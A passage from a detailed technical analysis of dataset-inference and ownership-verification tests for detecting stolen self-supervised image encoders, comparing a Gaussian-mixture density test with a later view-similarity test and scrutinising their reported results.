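Here h is a representation, π_k is the weight of cloud k, μ_k is its centre, and Σ_k is its covariance matrix, which sets its width and tilt. The weights add up to 1. Fitting usually starts from a random guess and alternates between two steps. The first calculates how much each cloud contributes to the density at each vector, and the second uses those contributions to move and reshape the clouds so that they fit the vectors better. With enough clouds, a mixture can approximate any smooth density.

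A mixture fits the vectors used to fit it better than new ones. If the arbitrator compared the private images used for fitting with held-out images, practically every encoder would look stolen, so the private images have to be divided into one part for fitting and another for the comparison.

A cloud with an unrestricted covariance matrix can tilt in any direction, but fitting one requires estimating about 2.1 million numbers for vectors of length 2,048. Dziedzic's group found that mixtures of these clouds sometimes overfitted, so in many experiments it allowed only diagonal matrices, which give a cloud a separate width along each of the 2,048 dimensions but no tilt. Overfitting should make the test less sensitive, but it should not cause false accusations, because neither of the two groups in the t-test was used to fit the mixture.

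The group chose settings such as the number of clouds by trying them on the victim encoder and on an untrained encoder with random weights. An untrained encoder is much easier to tell apart from the victim than an honest competitor's encoder is, so this tuning offers little protection against false positives.

### Why disguised vectors make little difference

Unlike the loss-based test, the density test does not use the projection head saved from the victim's training. The arbitrator fits a new mixture to the suspect encoder's outputs, so a thief gains little by reordering or rescaling the numbers in them.

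A one-dimensional example shows the cancellation. Suppose the suspect encoder returns a single number per image, and the mixture fitted to its outputs is a single Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The log-density at h is then −h²/2 − 0.92. Suppose three private testing images have outputs 0.5, −1 and 0.2, and three held-out images have outputs 1.5, −1.8 and 0.4. If the thief multiplies every output by 100, the new mixture has a standard deviation of 100, and every log-density falls by log 100, or 4.61.

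| Outputs | Private average | Held-out average | Δμ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1.13 | −1.86 | 0.73 |
| Multiplied by 100 | −5.74 | −6.47 | 0.73 |

The same holds for any reversible linear change y = A·h + b. It changes every vector's log-density by −log|det A|, which cancels in Δμ and leaves the t statistic unchanged. Padding the vectors with zeros also adds a constant to every log-density, provided the fitting software gives the zeros a small artificial width.

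The cancellation is exact only if the mixture can adapt to the change. Diagonal clouds can adapt to a shuffle, a shift or a separate rescaling of each number, but not to a rotation, which blends the numbers together and tilts the clouds. A rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so a customer could train an equally good linear classifier on the rotated vectors. The published experiments cover shuffling, padding and simple linear changes (the paper's examples are scaling and adding a constant). A thief might therefore have more success with a rotation if the test uses a diagonal mixture, although the arbitrator could probably undo it by first turning the vectors to their principal axes, the directions in which they vary most.

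### The arbitrator and the random split

The arbitrator in this scheme has more access than the owner had in the 2021 label-only test, because they hold the victim's training data and all the encoders involved. The private images therefore never reach the suspect, but the arbitrator has to see tens of thousands of them, whereas the classifier test used ten. The test uses only the encoders' output vectors, so an owner could also run it through a paid interface. At Clarifai's price of $3.20 per 1,000 queries, sending all 60,000 CIFAR10 images would cost $192, but the suspect would receive the entire private training set.

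In the protocol in the appendix to the longer version of *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models*, the arbitrator also pools the training and test images and splits them at random into the victim's training set and a private validation set, which serves as the held-out data. The t-test then uses every validation image and an equal number of training images.

The random split is essential because the test detects very small differences. With n images in each group, the gap between the averages has to exceed 1.645·√(2/n) standard deviations to give a p-value below 0.05. That is 2.3 percent of a standard deviation for 10,000 images and 1 percent for 50,000. If one group of photographs is slightly blurrier or easier than the other, the averages could easily differ by that much, and the arbitrator would accuse an honest company.

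The researchers met this problem with SVHN, a dataset of house-number images. Citing a 2019 study of dataset shift by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, they note that SVHN's official training and test sets come from different distributions. For the NeurIPS experiments they merged the two sets and trained the victim on a random 80 percent. Maini and colleagues had used the official sets as private and held-out data in 2021. This may help explain why a suspect who took 30 percent of the private digits got nearly the same effect as one who took them all, since any model trained on part of the official training set would have learned what distinguishes that set from the test set.

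The random draw has to happen before the victim trains. An owner whose encoder is already on the market can use the test only if they set aside a random sample then, and a suspect could dispute how random it was. This reduces the test's advantage over watermarks, which also require preparation. The ImageNet victim in the experiments was a public encoder that others had trained on the official training set, so the training data could not be redrawn.

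### Results on CIFAR10, SVHN and ImageNet

The ImageNet victim was a ResNet50 trained with SimSiam, which returns 2,048 numbers per image. The CIFAR10 and SVHN victims were ResNet34 encoders trained with SimCLR, which return 512. The thieves trained their copies with a contrastive loss, using 50,000 queries against the CIFAR10 and SVHN victims and up to 250,000 against the ImageNet one. The independent encoders were trained with SimCLR on other datasets. In the NeurIPS version, the CIFAR10 and SVHN mixtures had ten Gaussian components with full covariance and were fitted on half the private images. The ImageNet mixture had 50 components with diagonal covariance and was fitted on 100,000 private images, with another 100,000 used for testing.

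The table gives Δμ with the p-value in brackets, both averaged over three trials. Unlike the 2021 scores, Δμ has no upper limit, and its size cannot be compared between datasets.

| Encoder under test | CIFAR10 is private | SVHN is private | ImageNet is private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 18.92 (6×10⁻⁸²) | 23.88 (3×10⁻¹²⁵) | 7.09 (6×10⁻¹⁴) |
| Copy, SVHN queries | 3.04 (0.040) | 13.36 (6×10⁻⁴¹) | 4.04 (0.0003) |
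| Copy, CIFAR10 queries | 5.09 (9×10⁻⁷) | 4.61 (0.0002) | 6.21 (0.0001) |
| Copy, STL10 queries | 3.42 (0.0104) | 5.22 (10⁻⁵) | 5.87 (0.0001) |
| Copy, ImageNet queries | 3.47 (0.006) | 3.74 (0.0098) | 7.32 (3×10⁻⁵) |
| CIFAR10-query copy, shuffled | 4.98 (2×10⁻⁶) | 4.77 (0.0007) | 5.21 (0.0007) |
| CIFAR10-query copy, padded | 4.84 (3×10⁻⁶) | 3.08 (0.003) | 4.23 (0.002) |
| CIFAR10-query copy, rescaled or shifted | 5.11 (7×10⁻⁷) | 3.32 (0.006) | 3.98 (0.008) |
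| Independent, trained on CIFAR100 | −0.37 (0.37) | 0.52 (0.62) | 1.63 (0.075) |
| Independent, second dataset | 0.98 (0.30), SVHN | 0.56 (0.48), CIFAR10 | 0.69 (0.54), SVHN |

The test correctly gave all 12 undisguised copies p-values below 0.05 and all six independent encoders p-values above it. But 0.05 is a more lenient threshold than the 0.01 used in 2021. At 0.01, two of the four copies of the CIFAR10 encoder would have escaped, and one copy of the SVHN encoder would have only just passed.

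The copies that were easiest to detect were often made by querying the encoder with the victim's own dataset. An owner is unlikely to face this attack, because someone who has the private images can train on them directly. The other copies of the CIFAR10 encoder have p-values of 0.040, 0.0104 and 0.006.

If the test on the STL10-query copy compared 10,000 images with another 10,000, its p-value of 0.0104 corresponds to a gap of only about 3 percent of a standard deviation. A guess, based on one image's log-likelihood, about whether it was in the training set would be right less than 51 percent of the time. Pooling many images turns this small gap into evidence, as in the linear model of 2021, but the held-out images must then match the private ones to within a percent or two of a standard deviation.

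The disguised copies' p-values stayed below 0.01 in every case. In principle they should have equalled those of the undisguised copy, but on ImageNet the rescaled or shifted copy had a p-value of 0.008, against 0.0001 for the undisguised one. Part of this difference probably comes from the random start of the fitting, which would also make the p-value vary noticeably between runs on the same suspect. The researchers also scaled the vectors to length 1 before passing them to the mixture, so a constant added to the outputs of a CIFAR10 or SVHN encoder does not cancel exactly. On ImageNet they first standardised each number, which removes this problem.

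### Copies made with fewer queries

A thief who sends fewer queries gets a worse copy, and the test has less to detect. The longer version examines this with an SVHN encoder that the thief queried with CIFAR10 images. A simple classifier using the victim encoder's vectors classified 80.5 percent of SVHN digits correctly.

| Queries | Copy's accuracy on SVHN | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 19.3% | 0.69 |
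| 5,000 | 58.1% | 0.35 |
| 7,000 | 69.2% | 0.47 |
| 8,000 | 72.6% | 0.099 |
| 9,000 | 71.5% | 0.062 |
| 10,000 | 72.3% | 0.006 |
| 20,000 | 73.4% | 2×10⁻⁷ |
| 50,000 | 75.1% | 10⁻¹⁷ |

The p-value falls steeply after 9,000 queries, but by then the copy is almost as good as it will get. With 8,000 queries, the test is inconclusive and the copy is only 2.5 points less accurate than one made with 50,000. This undetected copy is also about five points more accurate on digits than an independent encoder trained on CIFAR100, which reached 67.7 percent, so the thief benefited from stealing the encoder.

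Within one series of queries, better copies are broadly easier to detect, as the researchers conclude, but this does not hold across series. The best copy of the CIFAR10 encoder was made with STL10 queries and scored 86.8 percent on CIFAR10, against the victim's 87.4, but its p-value was 0.0104. The copy made with CIFAR10 queries scored slightly lower, at 84.8 percent, yet its p-value was about 10,000 times smaller. How much a copy learns about the private images seems to depend more on the queries than on the copy's general quality.

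The thief could send the ImageNet victim 30,000 to 50,000 queries, depending on the images, before the p-value fell below 0.05 and stayed there. That range is equal to roughly 2.5 to 4 percent of the victim's 1.2 million training images. With STL10 queries, the p-value was still 0.063 at 50,000 queries and fell to 0.0001 at 100,000.

### Figures that do not fit together

One series of ImageNet results, obtained with CIFAR10 queries, is too erratic to measure copy quality. The p-value was 0.003 at 9,000 queries, 9×10⁻²¹ at 10,000, 0.092 at 30,000, 0.073 at 40,000 and 0.0001 at 50,000. The value at 10,000 is far smaller than the victim's own 6×10⁻¹⁴, which would make the evidence of training on the private data stronger for a rough copy than for the model trained on it. That value is either a misprint or the result of a fit that went wrong.

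The two versions of the paper also report different p-values for what seem to be the same encoders. The CIFAR10 victim has a p-value of 6×10⁻⁸² in the proceedings, but 5×10⁻¹⁷ in the main results of the longer version and 10⁻¹⁶ in its appendix. The longer version used different mixtures (20 diagonal clouds, fitted to 80 percent of the private images), which could explain the difference. For SVHN, nearly all the p-values for copies are larger in the proceedings, and the redrawn split could also have contributed.

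If the test had changed, the other figures should have changed too. But for the four copies of the CIFAR10 encoder, the p-values and effect sizes are identical to three digits in both versions. For the four copies of the ImageNet encoder, the p-values are identical, but the effect sizes differ by factors of 1.6 to 3.7. For instance, the SVHN-query copy has p = 0.000333 in both versions, but its Δμ is 14.79 in one and 4.04 in the other. A new fit would be unlikely to give the same p-values with different effect sizes, so one version probably combines figures from different runs.

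These discrepancies do not change the verdicts, because in both versions every copy has a p-value below 0.05 and every independent encoder has one above it. The exact p-values add little information beyond that.

### Two scores for how close a copy is

The researchers needed a measure of copy quality to tell whether a failed test came from a bad test or a bad copy. Accuracy on one downstream task is a poor measure because it depends on the task and reduces a long vector to a single label. The researchers proposed two scores that compare the suspect's vectors with the victim's on 20,000 private images, after subtracting the average and scaling each vector to length 1.

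The cosine similarity score averages the cosine similarity between the two encoders' vectors for each image. Both common ways of training a copy push it up. For vectors a and b of length 1,

|a − b|² = 1 − 2·a·b + 1 = 2(1 − cos(a, b)),

so a thief who reduces the squared error between the copy's vectors and the victim's is also raising the cosine, and a contrastive loss rewards a high cosine directly.

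Undisguised copies scored between 0.39 and 0.95, and no independent encoder listed beside them scored above 0.01. Some of this contrast comes from the order in which the researchers averaged and took the absolute value, though copies stand out clearly either way. Their definition takes the absolute value of each image's cosine before averaging, which would give about 0.035 for random directions in 512 dimensions. The scores reported for independent encoders are smaller than that and match the signed averages in the appendix, so the researchers must have taken the absolute value after averaging.

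If a thief shuffles the numbers in the copy's output vectors, they no longer line up with the victim's, and the cosine score for a copy of the SVHN encoder drops from 0.69 to 0.003. Padding the vectors has the same effect. An arbitrator could try to realign the vectors first, using an existing measure such as the orthogonal Procrustes distance, but the paper rejects such measures as too general and complex.

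The other score estimates mutual information, the amount that one encoder's vectors reveal about the other's. It is

I = H(victim) + H(suspect) − H(victim and suspect together),

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the vectors are. The researchers estimate H from the distance R between each vector and its nearest neighbour, as the average of log[(N − 1)·R^d] plus a constant that depends only on the number of dimensions d, with N vectors in the sample. For the joint entropy they join each pair of vectors end to end. They then rescale I so that an untrained encoder scores 0 and the victim scores 1 against itself. Reordering the numbers does not change the distance between two vectors, so shuffled copies keep their scores.

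This score has the opposite weakness, because it barely separates copies from independent encoders.

| Private data | Copies, mutual information | Independent encoders, mutual information | Copies, cosine | Independent encoders, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 0.73 to 0.89 | 0.12 and 0.63 | 0.50 to 0.95 | below 0.001 |
| SVHN | 0.94 to 0.96 | 0.90 and 0.90 | 0.69 to 0.91 | below 0.01 |
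| ImageNet | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.75 and 0.81 | 0.39 to 0.78 | about 0.002 |

An independent encoder scores 0.90 on SVHN, higher than every copy of the CIFAR10 encoder. Within SVHN, a copy made with 9,000 queries scores only 0.57, so it looks less related to the victim than independent encoders do. Dziedzic's group attributes this to the approximation in the estimate, and estimating entropy from 20,000 points in 512 or more dimensions is certainly crude. Another, more basic reason is probably that two independent encoders must share a great deal of information about a picture if both keep most of what is in it.

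The group suggests using the scores to support a positive test result. The cosine score can do this if the thief hasn't tried to hide the theft, though Sha and colleagues had found that it fell to zero after ordinary fine-tuning. The mutual information score should not count as evidence of theft.

### Retraining the copy

Fine-tuning also weakens the density test. The researchers took a copy of the SVHN encoder and continued its training on CIFAR10 images with a standard contrastive loss, without querying the victim again. After five passes the test still worked, with a p-value of 3×10⁻¹⁶ for 5,000 images and 5×10⁻¹² for 50,000. More passes over the 50,000 images removed the signal.

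| Passes over 50,000 CIFAR10 images | Δμ | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.53 | 5×10⁻¹² |
| 10 | 4.62 | 9×10⁻⁶ |
| 25 | 1.34 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| 100 | −0.53 | 0.85 |

(A positive effect with a p-value of 0.68 is impossible in a single one-sided test, where it would have to be below 0.5. Averaging several trials could produce it.)

Training the copies in the main experiments took 100 passes, so 25 more is a modest addition. The thief needs only some ordinary photographs, with no labels or private data. How serious the loophole is depends heavily on the accuracy of the retrained copies, which the two appendix tables on fine-tuning do not give. An independent encoder trained on CIFAR10 reached only 49.5 percent on SVHN digits, against about 75 percent for a copy, so long retraining on CIFAR10 may well destroy what the thief stole. That risk would be smaller for a thief who retrained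 on their own images of house numbers.

Maini and colleagues found that their classifier test survived fine-tuning, but they fine-tuned the stolen model for only five passes through the data. The density test also survives fine-tuning. The 2021 experiments did not test the effect of 25 passes on a classifier.

### Independent encoders from the same source

All six independent encoders in the 2022 results were trained on a different dataset from the victim's. An encoder trained on house numbers is not a hard case, because its data has no particular connection to CIFAR10's animals and vehicles. Dziedzic's group did not test the harder case of an honest competitor whose data comes from the same source as the victim's, as in the split of CIFAR10 that had produced false accusations against classifiers.

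Even among the easy cases, the CIFAR100 encoder came close, with a p-value of 0.075 when tested against ImageNet (0.079 in the longer version). An innocent encoder would get a value that low 7.5 percent of the time, so one such value among six encoders is unremarkable. But the figure is an average of three trials. If the trials were independent, an average that low would happen by chance about once in 500 times. If they reused the same images, it is again unremarkable. Nobody had redrawn ImageNet's official training and validation sets at random, and a slight difference between them would also push the value down.

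Three years later, another group (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2025) ran the missing experiment in *Dataset Ownership Verification in Contrastive Pre-trained Models*. They randomly split CIFAR10's training images into two halves, protected one, and used the official test images as held-out data. They trained 40 encoders, using ten combinations of method and architecture on each of four training sets, and ran the density test on all of them. Each p-value is again an average of three trials.

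| Suspect encoder's training data | Lowest p-value | Highest p-value | Flagged at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The protected half | 10⁻⁴ | 1 | 2 of 10 |
| All of CIFAR10 | 10⁻¹⁶ | 1 | 2 of 10 |
| The other half | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0 of 10 |
| SVHN | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0 of 10 |

The test flagged none of the ten encoders that honest competitors had trained on the other half. An average of three p-values is very unlikely to fall below 0.05 for an innocent encoder, so the absence of false positives is only weak evidence about a single test. The averages themselves are better evidence, because a correct test should scatter them around 0.5. Their mean is 0.495, and their spread is close to that expected of averages of three random p-values.

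This result helps narrow down why the classifier test flagged an honest model. The main suspected causes were CIFAR10's official test images and the regressor. The density test used the same held-out images but no regressor, and it found no difference for innocent encoders. That points towards the regressor, or another step specific to the classifier test, although encoders might be insensitive to a difference that shows up in classifiers' margins.

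In the other half of the experiment, the test recognised only four of the 20 encoders that had trained on the protected images, and three of those four used the same training method, BYOL. All 20 had seen the private images directly, so they should have been easier to detect than copies made through queries. The SimCLR encoder with a ResNet18, the nearest match to the 2022 victim, had p-values of 0.64 and 0.97, compared with 6×10⁻⁸² in 2022.

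On ImageNet, the density test failed to flag any of the ten pre-trained encoders, with p-values from 0.15 to 0.99. One was a ResNet50 trained with SimSiam, the same architecture and method as the 2022 victim, but its p-value was 0.56, compared with 6×10⁻¹⁴ in the 2022 result. Xie and colleagues also tested ImageNette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, but their detailed table for it repeats the CIFAR10 figures exactly, so only their summary is usable. It reports that the test flagged 30 percent of the encoders trained on protected data and none of the others.

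Xie and colleagues were presenting a rival method, so they had less reason to tune the density test than its inventors did. Their figures are not always consistent either, since an ImageNet encoder trained with SimCLR has a p-value of 0.15 in one table and 1 in another. Averaging p-values also makes detection less likely, because one high value is enough to push the average above 0.05.

Poor tuning would not explain the high values, though. Of the 20 encoders trained on protected images, ten had p-values of 0.90 or more. An innocent encoder's average over three independent trials would be that high less than once in 200 times, and none of the competitors trained on the other half came near that level. These encoders' outputs for the private images evidently did differ from their outputs for the held-out ones, but they lay in less dense regions. The one-sided test treats such a result as inconclusive.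 A two-sided test at the same 5 percent level would have flagged 11 of the 20 and still none of the 20 innocent encoders.

The test's premise that the vectors of private images lie close together may therefore be wrong for many encoders. Contrastive training pushes the vectors of different training images apart, which plausibly leaves them more spread out than the vectors of images the encoder has never seen. The successes with BYOL fit this explanation, since BYOL trains without dissimilar pairs. But SimSiam also trains without them, and all four of its CIFAR10 encoders gave results in the wrong direction, with p-values of 0.79 to 0.99.

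Xie and colleagues explain the failures differently. They think a density over the entire vector includes redundant information that obscures the useful signal. In their view, a test should measure only how similar an encoder's vectors are for altered versions of the same image, because that is what contrastive training directly changes.

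## 2022 to 2025: the cost on ImageNet and tests that use less data

Xie and colleagues also objected that the density test has to process an owner's entire training set, which they called "prohibitively time-consuming" for a dataset like ImageNet. Their own test needs about 0.1 percent of ImageNet's training images. The settings of the 2022 experiment and a running time that Xie and colleagues measured are enough to check their complaint. It is harder to tell whether their test can replace the density test, because they built it to catch people who train on a dataset without permission, and someone who copies an encoder through queries may never have had the dataset.

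### What one verdict costs

An arbitrator who runs the density test passes images through the suspect encoder and fits a Gaussian mixture to the resulting vectors. If the suspect is available only as a paid service, the arbitrator also pays for every image. The arbitrator has to repeat all of this for each suspect, because each encoder arranges its vectors differently and needs its own mixture.

For ImageNet, *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models* used 100,000 training images to fit the mixture and another 100,000 for the comparison. The held-out images presumably came from ImageNet's official validation set, which has 50,000, so one test takes at most 250,000 passes through the encoder. The victim is a ResNet50, which needs about 4 billion multiplications per image, or about 10¹⁵ in total. The resulting vectors take up about 2 gigabytes.

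The mixture had 50 clouds with diagonal covariance. Each cloud has a centre and a width in each of the 2,048 dimensions, and the cloud weights add 49 free numbers because they must sum to 1:

50 × (2,048 + 2,048) + 49 = 204,849 parameters.

A cloud with full covariance can also tilt, which takes 2,048 × 2,049 / 2 numbers in place of the 2,048 widths:

50 × (2,048 + 2,098,176) + 49 = 105,011,249 parameters.

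Each round of fitting a diagonal mixture covers 100,000 vectors, 50 clouds and 2,048 dimensions, or about 10¹⁰ combinations. Even a hundred rounds would add only about 0.1 percent to the arithmetic of the passes. With full covariance, each round would take roughly 2,048 times as much work, and a hundred rounds would take about twice as much arithmetic as the passes. The 2022 researchers said they chose diagonal clouds for efficiency.

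They also had too few images to fit full covariance matrices. If 50 clouds share 100,000 vectors evenly, each gets 2,000, which is too few in 2,048 dimensions. Each cloud would have zero width in some directions, and its density would be undefined unless the software added some artificial width. For a diagonal cloud, about 2,000 values are enough to estimate each variance to within about 3 percent.

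Query fees matter only if the arbitrator has no copy of the suspect model. At the $3.20 per 1,000 queries that Clarifai charged, querying 250,000 images would cost $800. Blind Walk needed fewer than 30,000 queries for 100 images. Dziedzic and Papernot, in *On stealing and defending self-supervised models*, describe an owner who has the training and test sets but can only query the suspect. That owner would also have to send 200,000 private images to a company they suspect of theft, which is probably a bigger deterrent than the fee.

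### Why the test needs thousands of images

The number of images the test needs depends on how differently the encoder represents private and held-out images, and the published figures allow an estimate. The 2022 paper lists Δμ as the effect size from the t-test, but its values are too large to be typical effect sizes and behave like t statistics. The table compares the p-value in the paper with the one each Δμ would imply if it were a t statistic.

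| Encoder | Δμ | p-value if Δμ is t | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN victim | 23.88 | 3×10⁻¹²⁶ | 3×10⁻¹²⁵ |
| CIFAR10 victim | 18.92 | 4×10⁻⁸⁰ | 6×10⁻⁸² |
| Copy of the SVHN encoder, SVHN queries | 13.36 | 5×10⁻⁴¹ | 6×10⁻⁴¹ |
| ImageNet victim | 7.09 | 7×10⁻¹³ | 6×10⁻¹⁴ |
| Copy of the ImageNet encoder, SVHN queries | 4.04 | 3×10⁻⁵ | 3×10⁻⁴ |

There would be no reason for a plain difference between two average log-likelihoods to match this well. The match is worse for most of the weaker results, but each figure is an average over three trials. The least significant trial contributes most to an average p-value, so the reported p-value tends to be larger than the average t statistic implies.

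If 7.09 is a t statistic, the gap per image follows from the sample sizes:

gap = t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of private and held-out images and the gap is in standard deviations of the log-likelihood. With 100,000 private and 50,000 held-out images the gap is 0.039, and with 50,000 of each it is 0.045.

To catch 90 percent of thefts with a threshold of α, the arbitrator needs about

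n = 2 × (z_α + 1.28)² / gap²

images in each group, where z_α is 1.645 for α = 0.05 and 2.33 for α = 0.01. The table applies this formula to three of the ImageNet results, taking the victim's gap as 0.04 and scaling the others by their t statistics.

| Encoder | Gap per image | Images per group, α = 0.05 | Images per group, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 0.040 | 10,700 | 16,300 |
| Copy, CIFAR10 queries | 0.035 | 14,000 | 21,200 |
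| Copy, SVHN queries | 0.023 | 33,000 | 50,000 |

The figures for copies are probably too low. The two versions of the 2022 paper give the same p-values for the copies but different effect sizes, so the p-values may be more reliable. They correspond to t statistics of 3.4 to 4.0 for all four copies, which would require 34,000 to 47,000 images per group even at α = 0.05. An arbitrator could therefore use only slightly fewer images in the comparison, because the validation set of 50,000 is only just large enough for the weakest copies.

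### Does it have to read all of ImageNet?

Xie and colleagues' description is accurate for the small datasets, where the 2022 researchers used the whole training set. On ImageNet, the 2022 researchers used 200,000 of about 1.28 million training images, or 16 percent, and they write that the private images in the test need not be the whole training set.

Xie and colleagues timed both tests on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet with SimCLR, using one NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card. The density test took 10,014 seconds (2 hours and 47 minutes), and their own test took 293 seconds. They say the density test takes longer because it has to process the entire dataset, presumably all 1.33 million training and validation images.

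That is about 133 images per second. Their own test processed up to 51,200 altered images in 293 seconds, or about 175 per second. The rates are similar, so running time seems to depend mainly on the number of images. A run with the 2022 settings should therefore take about 31 minutes, which reduces their speed advantage from a factor of 34 to about six.

| | Density test, all of ImageNet | Density test, 2022 settings | Xie and colleagues' test |
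|---|---|---|---|
| Training images used | 1.28 million | 200,000 | up to 1,600 |
| Images sent to the suspect | 1.33 million | up to 250,000 | 25,600 |
| Fee at $3.20 per 1,000 | $4,260 | $800 | $82 |
| Time on one RTX 4090 | 167 minutes | about 31 minutes (estimated) | 5 minutes |

Even the longest of these times hardly seems prohibitive. If the card rents for $1 an hour, testing one suspect on the whole dataset would cost less than $3, while training an ImageNet encoder costs thousands of dollars. The 2022 researchers ran their experiments on a machine with four older RTX 2080 cards. Speed would matter to an owner screening hundreds of public encoders, but for a single dispute the more serious problem is that the density test often failed in Xie and colleagues' experiments.

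On CIFAR10, however, their test can use more queries than the density test. It draws up to 11,520 images and alters each one eight times, which makes up to 92,160 queries. The density test would send 35,000, using the same protected half of CIFAR10 and the official test images. Their test sends the suspect model fewer different images, but a paid service would charge more than twice as much.

### Comparing altered views of one image

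Contrastive training teaches an encoder to give similar vectors to altered views of the same image. Xie and colleagues expect these vectors to be more similar for images the encoder trained on than for new ones. They measure this in two ways, both with cosine similarity.

They make eight views of each image by cropping, recolouring, flipping and sometimes removing the colour. Two global views each show 40 to 100 percent of the image, and six local views each show 5 to 40 percent. One measure, the unary relationship, is the average similarity between views of the same image, calculated separately for the one pair of global views, the 15 pairs of local views and the 12 mixed pairs.

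The binary relationship measures how stable the similarities between different images are. In each round of alterations, the owner calculates the similarity between every two images in a sample, which gives 496 numbers for 32 images. The owner then takes the average absolute change in these numbers between two rounds, with a minus sign so that a higher score means more stability. This also gives three scores, one for two global rounds, one for two local rounds and one for a global and a local round.

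Suppose three protected images have pairwise similarities of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.50 in one round and 0.34, 0.04 and 0.48 in the next. The changes are 0.04, 0.06 and 0.02, which average 0.04, so the score is −0.04. If three held-out images have an average change of 0.10, their score is −0.10, and the gap between the two groups is 0.06. If views of the same image have an average similarity of 0.92 for protected images and 0.88 for held-out ones, the unary gap is 0.04. Both gaps are positive, as expected for an encoder trained on the protected images.

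The complete test has four steps.

1. Train a "shadow" encoder on unrelated data, such as house numbers.
2. Draw a small sample of protected images and a small sample of held-out ones. Calculate the unary and binary gaps on the suspect encoder, adding up the three kinds of view pair for each.
3. Calculate the same gaps on the shadow encoder, and repeat the sampling K times. This gives 2K numbers for each encoder.
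4. Run a one-sided paired t-test. The null hypothesis is that the suspect's average gap is no larger than the shadow's, and a p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence of training on the protected images.

On ImageNet, each sample has 32 protected and 32 held-out images and K is 50, so the test compares 100 pairs of numbers. If the suspect's gaps exceeded the shadow's by 0.04 on average and the differences had a standard deviation of 0.1, the t statistic would be 0.04 / (0.1/√100) = 4, with a p-value of about 6×10⁻⁵.

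The unary and binary numbers in a sample come from the same images, so 100 pairs contain less evidence than 100 independent ones. If the two numbers were fully redundant, a p-value of 0.001 should be about 0.015. That would not change the ImageNet verdicts, but it could change one or two of the closest on CIFAR10.

The shadow encoder corrects for differences in how easy the images are. If the protected photographs are sharper than the held-out ones, views of them might agree better on any encoder, including the shadow. Subtracting the shadow's gap removes this effect, provided sharpness affects the shadow and the suspect in the same way. The density test has no such correction and relies on a random split of the data.

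### Results on CIFAR10 and ImageNet

Xie and colleagues ran their test on the same 40 CIFAR10 encoders used for the density test. For comparison, they adapted EncoderMI, a 2021 membership inference method that also relies on the similarity between altered views.

| Test | Flagged, of 20 CIFAR10 encoders trained on protected images | Flagged, of 20 innocent CIFAR10 encoders | Flagged, of 10 ImageNet encoders trained on protected images |
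|---|---|---|---|
| Density test | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| EncoderMI, adapted | 16 | 16 | 2 |
| Xie and colleagues' view test | 20 | 0 | 10 |

EncoderMI's failure shows why the held-out images matter. In the adapted version, the owner compares the suspect's similarities with the shadow's. An encoder that learned to ignore cropping especially well will have higher similarities on every image, whether or not it trained on that image. The view test compares gaps between protected and held-out images, so general differences between encoders mostly cancel out.

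In the view test, the innocent CIFAR10 encoders had p-values between 0.24 and 0.99. These included the ten trained on the other half of CIFAR10, a case in which the classifier test had wrongly flagged honest competitors' models as stolen. The guilty encoders had p-values from 10⁻²⁰ to 0.03, with the weakest results from the smallest vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. At a threshold of 0.01, the test would have missed that encoder when it had trained on the protected half alone.

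Most of the evidence on ImageNet came from the binary measure, the stability of similarities between images. For a ResNet50 trained with DINO, a contrastive method without dissimilar pairs, the unary measure alone gave a p-value of 0.02, the binary measure alone 0.003 and the two together 0.0004. With global views only, the p-value was 0.06, which would have been inconclusive. Local views probably help because small crops make the task harder, so a memorised image stands out more.

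Xie and colleagues also tried four ways in which a suspect might hide their use of the dataset.

- They stopped training early. The p-value for a ResNet18 rose from 10⁻¹² to 0.01 in the stricter of two versions.
- They trained with differential privacy at ε = 50. The p-values stayed at or below 0.01, but this level of ε gives almost no formal guarantee of privacy, so the test had little to overcome.
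- They fine-tuned an ImageNet encoder into a classifier for CIFAR10 or CIFAR100, and the test then used only the class probabilities. After 50 to 200 passes over the new data, the p-values were between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁸.
- They trained encoders on mixtures in which the protected images made up different shares of the CIFAR10 training set, and they report that the test worked across these shares.

The fine-tuning result is encouraging because 25 extra passes had been enough to hide a stolen encoder from the density test. However, the density test was used on a copy made through queries, while the view test was used on an encoder trained directly on the protected images.

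They also compared the test with a watermark based on CTRL, a backdoor attack on self-supervised encoders. The owner adds a trigger pattern to some of the images before publishing the dataset and later checks whether a suspect encoder gives unusually similar vectors to images with the trigger. The view test classified all 24 encoders correctly. The watermark identified all six that had trained on the dataset but also flagged nine of the 18 that hadn't, seemingly because the trigger makes an encoder give images similar vectors even if it never trained on the pattern.

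The detailed tables for ImageNette repeat the CIFAR10 figures for both the view test and the density test, so only a summary and a few separate experiments support the perfect score there. Only one of those experiments included innocent encoders, which were two ResNet18s trained on ImageWoof, a separate set of ten ImageNet classes. Their gaps were close to the shadow's.

The ImageNet experiment has no innocent encoder, because all ten suspects had trained on ImageNet, as had all three in the 2021 ImageNet experiment on classifiers. If ImageNet's validation photographs differ slightly from its training photographs, an encoder that had never trained on ImageNet might have a positive gap too. The shadow encoder is a poor safeguard against this because it trained on house numbers and may hardly respond to the differences between photographs of dogs. An encoder trained on another large collection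 of photographs would have been a suitable control.

### The weight that the owner has to choose

Before adding up the differences in the test, the owner multiplies each positive one by a number a and leaves the negative ones unchanged. Xie and colleagues used a = 1 for ImageNet, 10,000 for CIFAR10, 0.1 for ImageNette and 5 for the fine-tuned classifiers. They found that the best value depends on the protected dataset and the shadow encoder's data, and they advise the owner to choose one that suits the situation.

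This choice can make the test flag encoders that were not stolen. Suppose the suspect and the shadow both have a true gap of zero, but the suspect's gaps vary twice as much from sample to sample. With a = 10,000, the negative gaps hardly count, so the average weighted gap grows with the spread and is about twice as large for the suspect. If each encoder's gaps were normally distributed and the 60 pairs in the CIFAR10 test varied independently, the t statistic would average about 2.4, with a p-value near 0.01, so the test would often wrongly flag the suspect. With a = 1, positive and negative gaps cancel and the problem disappears.

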